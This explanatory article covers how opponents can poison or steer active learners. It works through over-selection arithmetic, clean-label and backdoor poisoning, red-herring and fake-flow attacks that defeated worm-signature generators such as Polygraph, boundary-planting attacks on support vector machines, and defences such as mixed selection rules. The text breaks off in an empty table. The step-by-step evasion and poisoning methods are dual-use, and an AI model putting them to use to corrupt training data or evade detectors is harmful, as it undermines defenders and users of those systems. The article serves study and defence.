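# How an opponent can steer the data collection of an active learner

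## How a learner chooses its own training data, and where an opponent can interfere

Active learning is a branch of machine learning in which the system picks which examples people label. Most classifiers learn from labelled examples, such as emails marked as spam or photographs marked with what they show. Labelling examples often costs far more than collecting them. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) reports that marking every individual sound in a speech recording can take 400 times as long as the recording lasts. An active learner uses its limited number of labels on the examples that should improve it most.

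A learner that chooses which examples to have labelled can need far fewer labels. In a toy problem that Settles uses, with 400 points in two clusters, a classifier reached 70 per cent accuracy when trained on 30 randomly drawn labels and 90 per cent when trained on 30 actively chosen ones. On the real task of telling newsgroup posts about baseball from posts about hockey, 30 labels gave 73 per cent accuracy with random selection and 81 per cent with active selection.

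Anyone who knows or guesses how the learner chooses its data can influence what it learns. An opponent can make examples of the kind the learner picks and leave them where it collects data. A tiny share of the available data then becomes a large share of the training data, and the opponent never has to alter the training set directly.

### The loop

The unlabelled examples from which the learner chooses form its pool. The person or process that supplies labels is the annotator (many papers write "oracle"). One round goes like this:

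1. The owner trains a model on a small set of labelled examples.
2. The model makes a prediction for every example in the pool, and a rule called the acquisition function turns each prediction into a score.
3. The learner takes the examples with the highest scores, as many as the round's budget allows.
4. The annotator labels them.
5. The owner moves them from the pool to the training set and retrains the model, which then scores what remains of the pool.

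In practice, the loop often ends when the money or time runs out. Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, surveyed 144 people who work on language processing and collected details of 33 recent projects with human annotators. In 13 of the 33, labelling stopped for one of these reasons.

In symbols, following *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025), the choice in round $t$ is

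$$x_t^* = \arg\max_{x \in U_t} AF(x;\, \theta_{t-1}),$$

where $U_t$ is the pool, $AF$ the acquisition function and $\theta_{t-1}$ the parameters of the model from the round before. The subscript on $\theta$ matters to an opponent, because the scores belong to one particular model and shift after every retraining. An example that would have scored high last week may score low today. The same formal set-up also assumes that the pool is a fair sample of the inputs on which the model will later be tested. A planted example (one that the opponent made or altered and placed where the learner may collect it) breaks that assumption, and the loop contains no step that would notice.

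A stream-based active learner has no stored pool. It receives examples one at a time and either sends each for labelling or discards it, for instance by comparing its score with a fixed threshold. A planted example then only has to clear the threshold, whereas in a pool it has to outscore nearly everything else. The budget limits how many planted examples are selected from a pool, but if the owner of a stream-based learner has set no cap, every one that clears the threshold is sent for labelling at the owner's expense.

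An opponent would have no examples to plant if the learner generated its own and asked for their labels. According to Settles, Baum and Lang tried this in 1992 with handwritten characters, but many of the images their network generated were artificial hybrids with no recognisable symbol, which human annotators could not label. Using existing data solves that problem but makes the learner depend on material that other people wrote, photographed or uploaded.

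### Scoring by uncertainty

The most common acquisition functions use uncertainty sampling, which picks the examples for which the current model's predictions are least certain. Romberg and colleagues found it in 13 of the 33 projects they collected, while the next most common family, which looks for disagreement among several models, appeared in 5. Commercial labelling services also use uncertainty sampling, so it is a sensible first guess for an opponent who knows nothing about a particular learner. However, 33 projects from a self-selected sample in one field are weak evidence about active learning in general.

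Suppose the model assigns probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ to the $K$ possible classes, and write $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ for the largest and second largest. The usual measures are:

- Entropy: $H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$. Higher means less sure.
- Margin: $p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$. Lower means less sure.
- Least confidence: $1 - p_{(1)}$. Higher means less sure.

In a three-class problem, the prediction (0.48, 0.47, 0.05) has an entropy of 0.352 + 0.355 + 0.150 = 0.857, compared with a maximum of $\ln 3 \approx 1.099$ for a uniform prediction. Its margin is 0.01 and its least-confidence score is 0.52. The prediction (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) is much more confident, so its entropy and least-confidence score are lower and its margin is larger.

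| Prediction | Entropy | Margin | Least confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.48, 0.47, 0.05) | 0.857 | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) | 0.392 | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) | 0.742 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | 1.089 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

With two classes, the three measures always agree because each favours the example whose probability is nearest to one half. With more classes they can disagree, as the last two rows show. A learner using margin would label (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) before (0.40, 0.30, 0.30), while a learner using entropy or least confidence would label them in the opposite order. An opponent who prepares examples for the wrong measure therefore has less effect.

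Uncertain examples lie near the decision boundary, the surface where the model's answer changes from one class to another. The first attacks, on classifiers called support vector machines, placed their examples there. None of the three formulas measures whether an example resembles others in the pool. Settles illustrates this with a lone point that sits on the boundary, far from all the others. Uncertainty sampling picks it, although its label would reveal little about the data as a whole. One remedy multiplies the uncertainty score by the example's average similarity to the rest of the pool, so that isolated examples rank lower. This seems less likely to help against an opponent who plants examples that look ordinary, or who plants enough similar examples that none is isolated.

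Diversity-based selection picks examples that differ from those already labelled, so that the training set covers varied regions of the input space. Hybrid rules weigh diversity against uncertainty. *From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee et al., 2025) surveys both kinds, along with newer systems in which a language model ranks the candidates directly.

### Over-selection

Over-selection is the planted examples' share of the chosen data divided by their share of the pool.

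Suppose an opponent has planted 50 of the 10,000 examples in a pool, and the learner has a budget of 100 labels. A learner that chose at random would select 50 × 100 / 10,000 = 0.5 planted examples on average. If the learner instead uses uncertainty sampling, and all 50 planted examples rank among the 100 most uncertain, it selects all 50. The opponent's examples then make up 0.5 per cent of the pool but 50 per cent of the new training data, so over-selection is 100.

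With $N$ examples in the pool, $P$ of them planted, a budget of $B$ and $c$ planted examples chosen,

$$\text{over-selection} = \frac{c/B}{P/N} = \frac{c/P}{B/N}.$$

The right-hand form divides the fraction of planted examples that the learner selects by the fraction of the pool that it labels. If the planted examples fit within the budget, over-selection is at most $N/B$. A learner that labels fewer examples is thus easier to steer. With 1,000 labels instead of 100, the same 50 planted examples would make up 5 per cent of the new data, and over-selection could not exceed 10.

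*Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that came close to getting all its examples into the top hundredth of a pool. The experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with the same proportions as the worked example, 0.5 per cent of the pool planted and 1 per cent chosen per round. After the planted images were tuned for high entropy, a learner that chose by entropy took 89.4 per cent of them in the first round, while a learner that chose at random took 0.8 per cent. About 45 per cent of the entropy learner's first-round labels therefore went to planted images, an over-selection of 89. Images tuned for entropy did even better against least confidence (95.8 per cent taken) and much worse against margin (32.4 per cent), which fits the disagreement between the measures in the table above.

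Zhi and colleagues obtained these numbers with an opponent that had full access to the model's parameters, which is a strong assumption. Over-selection also shrinks as the learner labels more data. After ten rounds, the entropy learner had labelled 10 per cent of the pool, including 89.4 per cent of the planted images. Their share of all the chosen data had fallen to about 4.5 per cent, and over-selection to about 9. That is still far above chance, but results from the first round alone show the attack at its strongest.

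### What a planted example has to achieve

Data poisoning means putting examples into a model's training data to change what the model learns. An active learner chooses its own training examples, so its opponent can't assume, as work on poisoning often does, that the bad examples are already in the training data. For the attack to succeed, the learner has to choose the planted example, the annotator has to give it a label that serves the opponent, and training on it has to change the model in the intended direction.

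The opponent usually does not control the annotator, which makes it hard to get a useful label for a planted example. Sometimes an automatic labelling procedure assigns the label the opponent wants. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) describes an early attack on a spam filter in which the opponent sent harmless-looking emails from a blacklisted address. The filter's automatic procedure labelled them as spam because of where they came from, and the filter learned to associate ordinary words with spam. This trick fails with a careful human annotator, so the opponent may turn to a clean-label attack, in which every planted example receives its correct label. For example, the annotator correctly labels a picture of a frog as "frog", but the picture contains a harmful detail that the annotator does not notice or has no reason to mention.

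When a learner selects examples it is uncertain about, the labels become harder for both the learner and its opponent to predict. An example that confuses the model may also confuse a human annotator, who might then choose the wrong class or discard the example. Of the 63 active-learning users in the survey by Romberg and colleagues, 37 named hard annotation cases as an obstacle.

A point can be selected for training and still barely change the model. The lone point in Settles's illustration is easily selected but teaches the model almost nothing. Zhi and colleagues found a similar problem when they tried to implant a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when an input carries the opponent's trigger, such as a small patch or a faint ripple across the image. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of test inputs carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the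 opponent's chosen class. In one experiment with one of their two trigger designs, this rate stayed around 10 per cent, about what guessing among ten classes would give, even when they forced every planted image into training from the first round. A high over-selection figure therefore indicates exposure to the planted data, and the damage to the model has to be measured separately.

The three demands can also conflict. A conspicuous trigger is easier for the model to learn but also easier for the annotator to spot. Adding a trigger to an image can make the model more confident about that image, so the learner does not select it.

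### What the opponent can do, and what for

The easiest way for an opponent to interfere is to add examples. In *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, Carlini (2021) considers a model owner who scrapes training images from the public internet, so anyone who can upload a picture controls a little of the data. More elaborate methods use honeypots, which are decoys set up to attract visitors. Security teams run honeypots to capture samples of attackers' traffic, and an attacker who recognises one can send it whatever they want the team's learner to train on. An opponent can also run its own honeypot and wait for a data collector to visit.

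Altering examples requires more access. In the attack Zhi and colleagues describe, the opponent modifies some newly arriving images before they enter the pool but cannot change the labels or the original training data. Deleting examples can also help the opponent, because planted examples compete with natural ones in the pool, and removing the strongest natural candidates moves the planted ones up the ranking. Where the learner collects data from participants, such as phones that contribute to a shared model, the opponent can create many fake participants, called Sybil identities, to raise its chances of being picked.

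Attacks also differ in what the opponent knows about the model. In a white-box attack the opponent sees the model's parameters, in a grey-box attack only its confidence scores, and in a black-box attack only its final answers. Confidence scores are enough to compute all three uncertainty measures for any example the opponent tries. An opponent who sees only final answers has to infer where the decision boundary is. Miller and colleagues argue that defenders should not rely on secrecy and that an opponent could plausibly know the whole classifier. They find it less plausible that the opponent also knows every detector running alongside it.

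The bluntest attack, called an availability attack, makes the model too inaccurate to use. Carlini cites a case in which changes to 1 per cent of a spam filter's training data reduced its accuracy to chance. A targeted attack makes the model wrong about one particular input without lowering its general accuracy. A backdoor is more flexible, since the opponent can later put the trigger on any input, and it is hard to notice because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

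An opponent can aim to waste the labelling budget only because the learner chooses which examples get labelled. In the worked example, 50 worthless planted examples would use up half the labels even if the annotator rejected every one. The rejected examples would not damage the model, but it would be undertrained, and a project that stops when the money runs out could not replace those 50 labels.

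### Chosen data look odd even without an opponent

Comparing the chosen examples with the data the model meets in use is a weaker check for interference than it sounds, because active learning distorts the training data by design. *Interpretable Active Learning* (2017) describes how a labelled set that starts out representative drifts away from the true distribution as the learner adds examples near the boundary.

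*On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) describes precisely how choosing examples biases training. The owner wants to minimise the population risk $r$, the model's average loss over all the inputs it will meet, but computes the average loss over the $M$ chosen examples. That average would be an unbiased estimate of $r$ if the examples were drawn at random from the population. Because the learner picked them for being difficult, the estimate is biased, and training optimises the wrong objective.

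Their correction gives each chosen example a weight. If the learner draws its $m$-th example from a pool of $N$ with probability $q_m$, the weight is

$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right).$$

An example that the learner was especially likely to pick counts for less. In a pool of 10,000 with a budget of 100, a first pick whose chance of selection was 100 times the uniform chance gets a weight of about 0.02. Farquhar and colleagues had no opponent in mind, but their formula also means that planted examples count, on average, for no more than their share of the pool, however likely the learner is to pick them.

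The correction requires a learner that chooses with some randomness and gives every example in the pool a chance of being picked, whereas the usual rule takes the examples with the top scores. It helps simple models such as linear regression but can be useless or harmful for neural networks, where the uncorrected bias seems to act as a helpful constraint on learning. Owners of neural networks therefore have a good reason to leave the bias uncorrected, whether or not they face an opponent.

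Some practitioners know about the skew. In the survey by Romberg and colleagues, 10 of the 57 respondents who had never used active learning said they had wanted to avoid sampling bias. The skew also makes tampering hard to spot, because an active learner collects many strange borderline cases even when no one has interfered.

### Why few people look at the pool

Unlabelled data get "strictly less review" than labelled data, as Carlini puts it, because the point of using them is to avoid paying people to go through them by hand. Inspecting every item would cost about as much as labelling it. Carlini studied semi-supervised learning, in which the model guesses labels for the unlabelled examples and trains on those guesses. Planting examples amounting to 0.1 per cent of the unlabelled data was enough to make the model misclassify a chosen image.

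Active learning is better protected here because an annotator looks at every example that enters the training set. But the annotator's job is to say what an example shows, and nobody checks at that stage where it came from, who made it or why the learner picked it. The annotator can therefore label a clean-label example correctly without detecting the attack. Xia and colleagues also describe systems in which a language model supplies the labels at a fraction of the cost of human work. In such a system, a planted example can get from the open web into the training set without a person seeing it.

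## Worm signatures and intrusion detectors learned from captured traffic

Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine over a network, were an early reason for researchers to let a learner collect its own data. Firewalls and intrusion detectors stopped known worms using signatures, byte patterns that appear in every copy of a worm. Analysts wrote most signatures by hand, which was too slow to stop a fast-spreading worm, so in the 2000s several research groups built systems that captured suspicious traffic and derived signatures from it automatically.

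*Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) describes the main ways of capturing worm traffic. Honeycomb kept every flow (the data sent over one connection) that reached its honeypots, since ordinary users have no reason to contact a decoy. A double honeynet kept only the traffic that a honeypot sent out after a worm had infected it. Autograph used no decoys. It looked for machines that probed many unused addresses, as infected machines do when they search for victims, and kept what those machines sent next.

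An outsider could satisfy any of these rules on purpose. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) recount in *Adversarial Machine Learning* how Chung and Mok did this with Autograph. The attacking machine scanned the network so that Autograph would class it as infected. It then sent packets that imitated legitimate requests for a resource, and Autograph learned a rule that blocked real users from that resource. Like the spam filter that relied on a blacklist, Autograph labeled data by its source.

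### The red-herring attack

Autograph and Honeycomb worked poorly against polymorphic worms, which scramble most of their bytes in each new copy. A few bytes must stay fixed for the worm to break into the vulnerable program. *Polygraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2005) presented a system that searched for several of these fixed fragments at once. A year later, *Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) showed how to defeat that system.

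Polygraph kept a pool of suspicious flows and a pool of innocuous ones. Its simplest learner, the conjunction learner, found every byte string that all the suspicious flows had in common and flagged any later flow that contained all of those strings. The attack, in the version called the dropped red herring, goes like this:

1. The worm's author adds a set of spurious strings, say 400, to every copy. The worm doesn't need them to break in.
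2. The trap captures some copies. The 400 strings appear in all of them, just as the fixed bytes do, so the learner puts everything into the signature.
3. Once the signature is in use, the worm leaves out one spurious string. New copies no longer contain everything in the signature, and the detector misses all of them.
4. The learner captures one of the new copies, finds that the missing string was not essential, and issues a signature with 399 spurious strings.
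5. The worm leaves out another string, and the cycle repeats until none remain.

The detector therefore misses every copy of a worm with $\alpha$ spurious strings until the learner has captured $\alpha$ samples. Newsome and colleagues simulated how far a worm spreads during this delay. They assumed a million vulnerable machines and a learner that monitored 1,000 of the internet's roughly 4.3 billion addresses. A worm that picks addresses at random then infects about one thousandth of the remaining vulnerable machines between one capture and the next. They assumed that the learner needs five samples of an ordinary polymorphic worm, which by then has infected $1 - 0.999^5$ of the machines, or about 0.5 per cent. A worm with 400 spurious strings infects $1 - 0.999^{400}$, or 33 per cent, before the learner has enough samples.

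The simulation favoured the defender by assuming that the learner recognised every captured worm and delivered each new signature everywhere at once. The result depends heavily on how many addresses the trap monitors. With 10,000 instead of 1,000, the same formula gives about 4 per cent.

The worm's author also has to find out when a new signature appears, although dropping a string late costs the worm little. A randomised version avoids the problem by including each spurious string in each copy with probability $p$. After $s$ captures, about $\alpha p^s$ of the strings happen to have appeared in every sample and are still in the signature. A new copy contains all of these with probability $p^{\alpha p^s}$, so the share of worms that the detector misses is

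$$F(s) = 1 - p^{\,\alpha p^s}.$$

With 400 strings and $p = 0.995$, about 242 remain in the signature after 100 captures, and the detector misses 70 per cent of new copies. By the same formula, it still misses about 15 per cent after 500 captures. Newsome and colleagues checked these predictions by building the attack around a real exploit for a web server, and the measured rates matched. In the simulated outbreak, the randomised version, with $p = 0.999$, infected 30.5 per cent of the vulnerable machines.

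The red-herring attack is a clean-label attack, because every captured sample really is a worm, and even a perfect annotator would not stop it.

Some learners resist red herrings. Hamsa, a successor to Polygraph, stopped adding strings to a signature once the signature matched few enough innocuous flows. With the settings that made Polygraph miss 70 per cent of worms, Hamsa missed 5 per cent. Polygraph also had a naive Bayes learner, which scored each string and added the scores as if the strings were independent evidence. It set its alarm threshold from innocuous traffic, so extra strings in the worm raised the worm's score without raising the threshold, and leaving them out later did not help the worm evade detection.

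### Could a mixture of models isolate the red herring?

One defense against the attack is to replace the single signature with a mixture of models, which has a separate component for each group of captured samples. If one component fit the samples with red herrings, the others could still describe the worm by its fixed bytes, and an attacker who dropped the herrings would disable only that one component.

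Grouping can separate the spurious strings from the fixed bytes only if the learner has also captured samples without those strings. In the version of the attack that later drops the strings, every early sample carries all 400, so they always occur with the fixed bytes and no grouping method can separate them. In the randomised version, each copy carries its own random selection of strings, so there is no clean group either.

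Polygraph already used something like a crude mixture, sorting suspicious flows into clusters and writing one signature per cluster. Newsome and colleagues showed that this makes the detector miss more worms. Suppose the samples in one cluster share the fixed bytes and herrings 1, 2 and 3, while those in another share the fixed bytes and herrings 2, 3 and 4. A single signature for all the samples would require the fixed bytes and herrings 2 and 3. With two separate signatures, the detector flags a worm only if it also contains herring 1 or herring 4.

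A mixture of probabilistic models would tolerate partial matches better than clusters with all-or-nothing signatures. But much of that advantage would come from scoring strings by degree, which Polygraph's Bayes learner already did with one model. The case for a mixture seems stronger where the opponent reaches only some of the learner's sources, because the others still supply examples of the same class without the opponent's red herring.

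### Fake flows sent beside the worm

Polygraph clustered its flows because traps also catch harmless traffic. The Polygraph paper reported that the system could cope when 80 per cent of the suspicious pool was such accidental noise. Perdisci and colleagues later asked how much noise it could tolerate if an opponent designed it.

In their attack, the worm sends a fake flow along with the real one to every machine it tries to infect. The fake flow doesn't have to infect the machine, so the worm's author can shape it freely. The author doesn't need to know which trap is in use. A honeypot records both flows, and a scan detector keeps everything a scanning machine sends. A double honeynet ignores the first fake flow but records what its infected honeypot sends out, which again includes both the worm and a fake flow.

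Each fake flow lacks the worm's fixed bytes but shares some random strings with the one worm copy it accompanies. At each step, Polygraph merges the two clusters whose common strings are rarest in innocuous traffic. Two worm copies share only the few fixed bytes and the standard format of a web request. A worm copy and its fake share longer random strings that almost never occur in innocuous traffic, so Polygraph tends to pair them. The resulting signature matches no other copy of the worm. Clustering then stops, because merging the pairs would leave little besides the request format, which innocuous traffic also contains.

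The Bayes learner needed a different trick. It scored each string $t$ as

$$\lambda_t = \log \frac{p(t \mid \text{suspicious})}{p(t \mid \text{innocuous})}.$$

Perdisci and colleagues put overlapping fragments of phrases into the fake flows, choosing phrases that occur in a modest share of ordinary web requests, such as the name of a browser version found in 12.2 per cent of them. The learner counted each fragment as separate evidence, so an ordinary request from that browser could outscore the worm. In one experiment with one fake flow per worm copy, the highest threshold that caught the worms also flagged 11.74 per cent of innocuous flows, and any higher threshold missed every worm.

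Newsome and colleagues independently found a related attack that needs no fake flows, because the worm itself carries features that occur together in a small share of legitimate traffic. As a precaution, Polygraph drew its innocuous pool from old traffic, recorded before anyone was likely to know the worm's fixed bytes. Newsome and colleagues noticed that an opponent could get around this by sending traffic with chosen features long before having an exploit, waiting for it to enter the innocuous pool, and then building the worm around those features.

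To measure how often noise injection works, Perdisci and colleagues put five copies of the worm into the suspicious pool, each with one or two fake flows. They counted the attack as successful if no signature from Polygraph's two clustering-based learners (the conjunction learner and a variant that also recorded string order) matched the worm, and if the Bayes signature could catch it only by flagging more than 1 per cent of innocuous flows. They ran the test 45 times with one pair of phrases and 20 times with another.

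| Share of runs without a useful signature | First pair, 1 fake flow | First pair, 2 fake flows | Second pair, 1 fake flow | Second pair, 2 fake flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 73.3% | 88.9% | 65% | 95% |
| Ordered strings | 60.0% | 73.3% | 40% | 90% |
| Bayes | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| All three at once | 44.4% | 62.2% | 20% | 85% |

Perdisci and colleagues conclude that 50 per cent noise, or one fake flow per worm, was enough to stop Polygraph from producing useful signatures most of the time. That is true of most of its three learners when each is run alone. But a defender could run all three, and at that noise level at least one still produced a useful signature in more than half the runs. Defeating all three in most runs took two fake flows per worm, or 67 per cent noise. This is still below the 80 per cent claimed for Polygraph, but by less than the 50 per cent figure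 suggests. Polygraph's code was not public, so Perdisci and colleagues tested a version they had written from the published description.

### Defences that run the suspicious traffic

A list of forbidden phrases would do little against the attack on the Bayes learner, because Perdisci and colleagues found about 300 candidate phrases in 5,000 web requests, and a worm can switch between them over time. Counting each byte of a flow towards only one matching string would weaken the attack, but they expected it to remain partly effective.

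A stronger defence is to run the vulnerable program on a monitored machine and check whether a flow takes control of it. This keeps fake flows out of the suspicious pool, but not red herrings, because a real worm carries them. To remove red herrings, the monitor also has to identify which bytes made the exploit work, and Newsome and colleagues recommended research on this. Monitoring slowed a server considerably, however, and each sensor had to run the vulnerable software. Perdisci and colleagues added that the monitoring techniques of the time were largely limited to worms that attacked applications and did not work against those that attacked the operating system.

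### How far these systems were active learners

The worm systems selected where to listen and which flows to keep, and they retrained as new samples arrived. Much like active learners, they were also meant to reduce the work of labelling. Newsome and colleagues describe the initial labelling step as often too resource-intensive to apply to all traffic, and the learner was intended to replace it with a method that needed fewer resources.

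These systems had no acquisition function that depended on the current model. Honeycomb kept a flow because it had arrived at a decoy, regardless of the signatures Honeycomb had at the time. There were therefore no uncertainty scores for an opponent to estimate and no ranking to influence. Attacks on support vector machines, by contrast, target the model's decision boundary, which moves when the model changes.

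In the runs with one fake flow per worm, five of the ten flows in the suspicious pool were fake. The experiments did not model the rest of the network's traffic. If those ten flows had arrived among 100,459 ordinary ones, the number in the innocuous pool that Perdisci and colleagues used, the fake flows would have been about 0.005 per cent of the traffic but half of the suspicious pool, an over-selection of about 10,000.

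The worm cases are therefore good evidence of what happens when an opponent can reach the place where a learner collects its data, but they don't bear on whether uncertainty sampling makes a learner easier or harder to steer. The dropped red herring attack comes closest to an attack on the full active learning loop, because the worm changes its behaviour after each retraining.

### Adding and deleting examples

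Some intrusion detectors of the late 2000s did query by uncertainty, and sent an analyst the traffic they could not classify confidently to be labeled. Zhao, Long and colleagues (2012), in *Sampling Attack against Active Learning in Adversarial Environment*, described the contest between an attacker and this kind of learner as a game, and cited *Paragraph* as a predecessor. They proposed two attacks on the sampling step, one that adds examples and one that deletes them. Both reduced the sampling efficiency of an active learner based on naive Bayes. The abstract does not name a data set or give the size of the loss, so it supports only the claim that such attacks can work.

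Naive Bayes is exposed to added examples because it sums the scores of an example's features. An opponent who knows roughly what those scores are can combine features that cancel out. Suppose attacks and normal traffic are equally common, and an example has three features with scores of +1.5, +0.5 and −2.0. The scores sum to zero, so the classifier gives each class a probability of one half, and uncertainty sampling ranks the example at the top. Even if the analyst labels it correctly, that label may go to a combination of features that never occurs in real traffic.

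Deletion leaves fewer traces. If an opponent removes the 100 most uncertain examples from a pool, a learner with a budget of 100 labels misses the examples it would have ranked as most useful and takes the next 100 instead. These are all genuine and the annotator labels them correctly, so an inspection of the training set would find nothing wrong.

An opponent who produces the traffic can withhold data without access to the pool, which deleting stored data would require. Newsome and colleagues mention a worm that attacks its targets in order, starting with those the defender is least likely to be monitoring. The learner would then receive few samples until much of the network was infected.

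## Examples planted on the decision boundary

A learner that uses uncertainty sampling picks the unlabelled example nearest its decision boundary. An opponent who knows where the boundary runs can put an example exactly on it and expect the learner to pick that example next. Brad Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues used this idea against a support vector machine in *Adversarial Active Learning* (2014).

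Their paper is a list of open problems. They argue that classifiers in hostile settings need active learning more than others do, because people who want to evade a classifier keep changing their methods and the owner constantly needs new labels. But active learning relies on assumptions that an opponent can break, and it amplifies some weaknesses of ordinary classifiers. The paper also presents SALT, a software testbed for building and studying active learners in such settings.

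A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. The linear version gives each example $x$ a score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. The sign of the score determines the class, and the boundary lies where the score is zero. An example's distance from the boundary is $|f(x)|/\|w\|$, and uncertainty sampling picks the closest example. An example on the boundary has distance zero, so no other example in the pool can rank above it.

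In *Adversarial Learning*, David Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017) criticised the 2014 attack. By their account, the test problem had only two features, and the opponent knew the selection rule, the true distribution of the data and the exact boundary after every retraining. In each round, the opponent added one example near the boundary, chosen so that its label would lower accuracy as much as possible. They thought it unrealistic for an opponent to know this much. They also believed that the attack depended on the annotator mislabelling the planted examples, so they built a version without wrong labels to see how much damage remained.

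### Planting the least useful example

In their version, the learner labels one example per round and then retrains. Before each choice, the opponent does the following:

1. It takes every example in the pool and in the training set and projects it onto the current boundary, which means moving it by the shortest route until its score is zero.
2. It estimates the expected utility of each projected example, meaning how good the model would probably be after training on it.
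3. It adds the example with the lowest expected utility to the pool.

The projection of $x$ onto the decision boundary is $x - \frac{f(x)}{\|w\|^2}\,w$. Suppose the current weights $w$ are $(1, 0.5)$ and the offset is zero. The point $(3, -1)$ has a score $f(x)$ of 2.5, and $\|w\|^2$ is 1.25, so the opponent subtracts $2 \times (1, 0.5)$ and gets $(1, -2)$. The score there is $1 - 1 = 0$.

The expected utility of an example $x$ is

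$$\tilde U(x) = \sum_{k} P(k \mid x)\,\frac{A_k + B_k}{N},$$

where $P(k \mid x)$ is the current model's probability that $x$ belongs to class $k$, and $N$ is the number of labelled and unlabelled examples together. $A_k$ and $B_k$ measure how well the model would do on the labelled and the unlabelled examples after training on $x$ with the label $k$. If $Q_k$ stands for the probabilities of that retrained model,

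$$A_k = \sum_{\text{labelled } (z,\,c)} Q_k(c \mid z), \qquad B_k = \sum_{\text{unlabelled } z}\;\sum_{c} P(c \mid z)\,Q_k(c \mid z),$$

with $x$ itself now among the labelled examples.

To calculate it, the learner retrains the model as if the annotator had given $x$ a certain label. For each labelled example, it takes the probability that the retrained model assigns to the known label. For each unlabelled example, it takes the probability that the current and retrained models would agree if each model's answer were drawn at random from its own probabilities. It then averages these numbers over all $N$ examples. Because the annotator's label is not yet known, the learner repeats the calculation for the other label and weights the two results by the probability that the current model assigns to each label.

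The formula therefore estimates the retrained model's accuracy, using the current model's predicted probabilities in place of the missing labels. Suppose the current model gives an unlabelled example a probability of 0.8 of belonging to class 1. If retraining raises this to 0.9, the example contributes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If retraining lowers it to 0.2, the example contributes 0.32. An example with a current probability of 0.5 contributes 0.5 whatever the retrained model predicts. So a label scores well if it strengthens the current model's predictions and badly if it reverses them. In an easy problem most early predictions are right, so an opponent who plants the example with the lowest utility will usually do harm.

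The attack needs two trial retrainings per candidate, or about 400 per label in the experiments below. That takes little computation with a linear model and a few dozen labels, but would take a great deal with a large neural network. The probabilities were also rough, because David Miller and colleagues converted the support vector machine's scores to probabilities with a curve fitted to only ten labelled examples.

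### A problem with two features

The first experiment reused the two-feature problem from 2014. The two classes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and are centred at $(2, 0)$ and $(-2, 0)$. The best boundary is the vertical axis. Each centre is two standard deviations away from it, so about 2.3 per cent of points fall on the wrong side, and no classifier can have a lower average error rate. David Miller and colleagues drew 105 points from each class. The learner started with ten labelled points, the conversion to probabilities used another ten, and the remaining 190 formed the pool. The annotator labelled every point according to which side of the axis it was on.

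The opponent planted one example in the pool each round, and with pure uncertainty sampling the learner picked it every time. The planted example made up about 0.5 per cent of the pool but all of the newly labelled data, so it was over-selected by a factor of about 190, the maximum for a pool of that size. In one illustrative run, the boundary had visibly tilted away from the vertical after nine labels. Averaged over ten trials with different starting labels, the attack lowered accuracy for about the first 15 labels. The learner then recovered and learned a good boundary, even though the opponent had supplied every new training example.

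The recovery makes sense because a correct label on a planted point limits where the learner can put the boundary. The planted point $(1, -2)$ described above lies to the right of the vertical axis, so the annotator assigns it to the right-hand class, and the boundary then has to pass to its left. The retrained model can achieve this by turning its line towards the vertical, which is an improvement, or by sliding the whole line to the left, which makes the upper half worse because that half was already too far left. With ten labels, little prevents the line from sliding. As labels accumulate at different heights on both sides, the vertical axis still fits all of them, but fewer other lines do.

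David Miller and colleagues noticed that an opponent who keeps planting examples on the learner's boundary starts to help the learner once that boundary is close to the best one. Each planted example is then a correctly labeled point near the best boundary, which is the kind of example that helps the learner refine its own.

### Telling fives from sixes

The second experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The learner had to tell 5s from 6s using 784 features, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image. The numbers of starting labels and pool examples were the same as before, and the test set had 456 fives and 462 sixes. The results were again averages over ten trials.

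Here the attack delayed learning much longer. Of all the selection rules, uncertainty sampling had the lowest error without the attack and the highest with it. A plausible reason is that the boundary can move in many more directions. A line in the plane has two free parameters, its angle and its position, so a few well-spread labels fix it, while a flat boundary in 784 dimensions has 784 free parameters. A correct label on the boundary still corrects the model at one point, but the opponent can choose from many points that leave the rest of the boundary almost as wrong as before.

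For the digits, the annotator was itself a support vector machine, trained on the entire data set. A flat boundary can separate the two digits perfectly, so this annotator gave every real image its true label. It also labeled every planted image, however strange, including some that showed a 5 and a 6 on top of each other.

A person might refuse to label such an image. *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany*, a theoretical study, builds on earlier observations that human annotators abstain on difficult queries until they have seen enough to decide. David Miller and colleagues note that annotators can defeat other researchers' attacks by rejecting examples they cannot confidently classify, but did not include this option in their own experiments.

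Rejected images would still use up labelling effort. If the opponent planted a new image on the boundary every round and the annotator rejected each one, a learner using pure uncertainty sampling would get no new labels, so its boundary would not move.

### Mixing selection rules

The first published defences against this kind of attack came soon after 2014. *Defending active learning against adversarial inputs in automated document classification* (Pi, Lu and colleagues, 2016) addressed active learners that sort documents. A year later, David Miller and colleagues proposed a mixed strategy. For each label, with probability $p$, the learner picks either the example with the highest $\tilde U$ (maximum expected utility) or a random example. Otherwise it uses uncertainty sampling, which is a good way to discover classes that nobody has labelled yet, such as a new type of network attack.

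They reported the error rates in graphs. The comparisons came out as follows, with maximum expected utility as the other rule in the mixture:

| Selection rule | Two features, attack | Digits, attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
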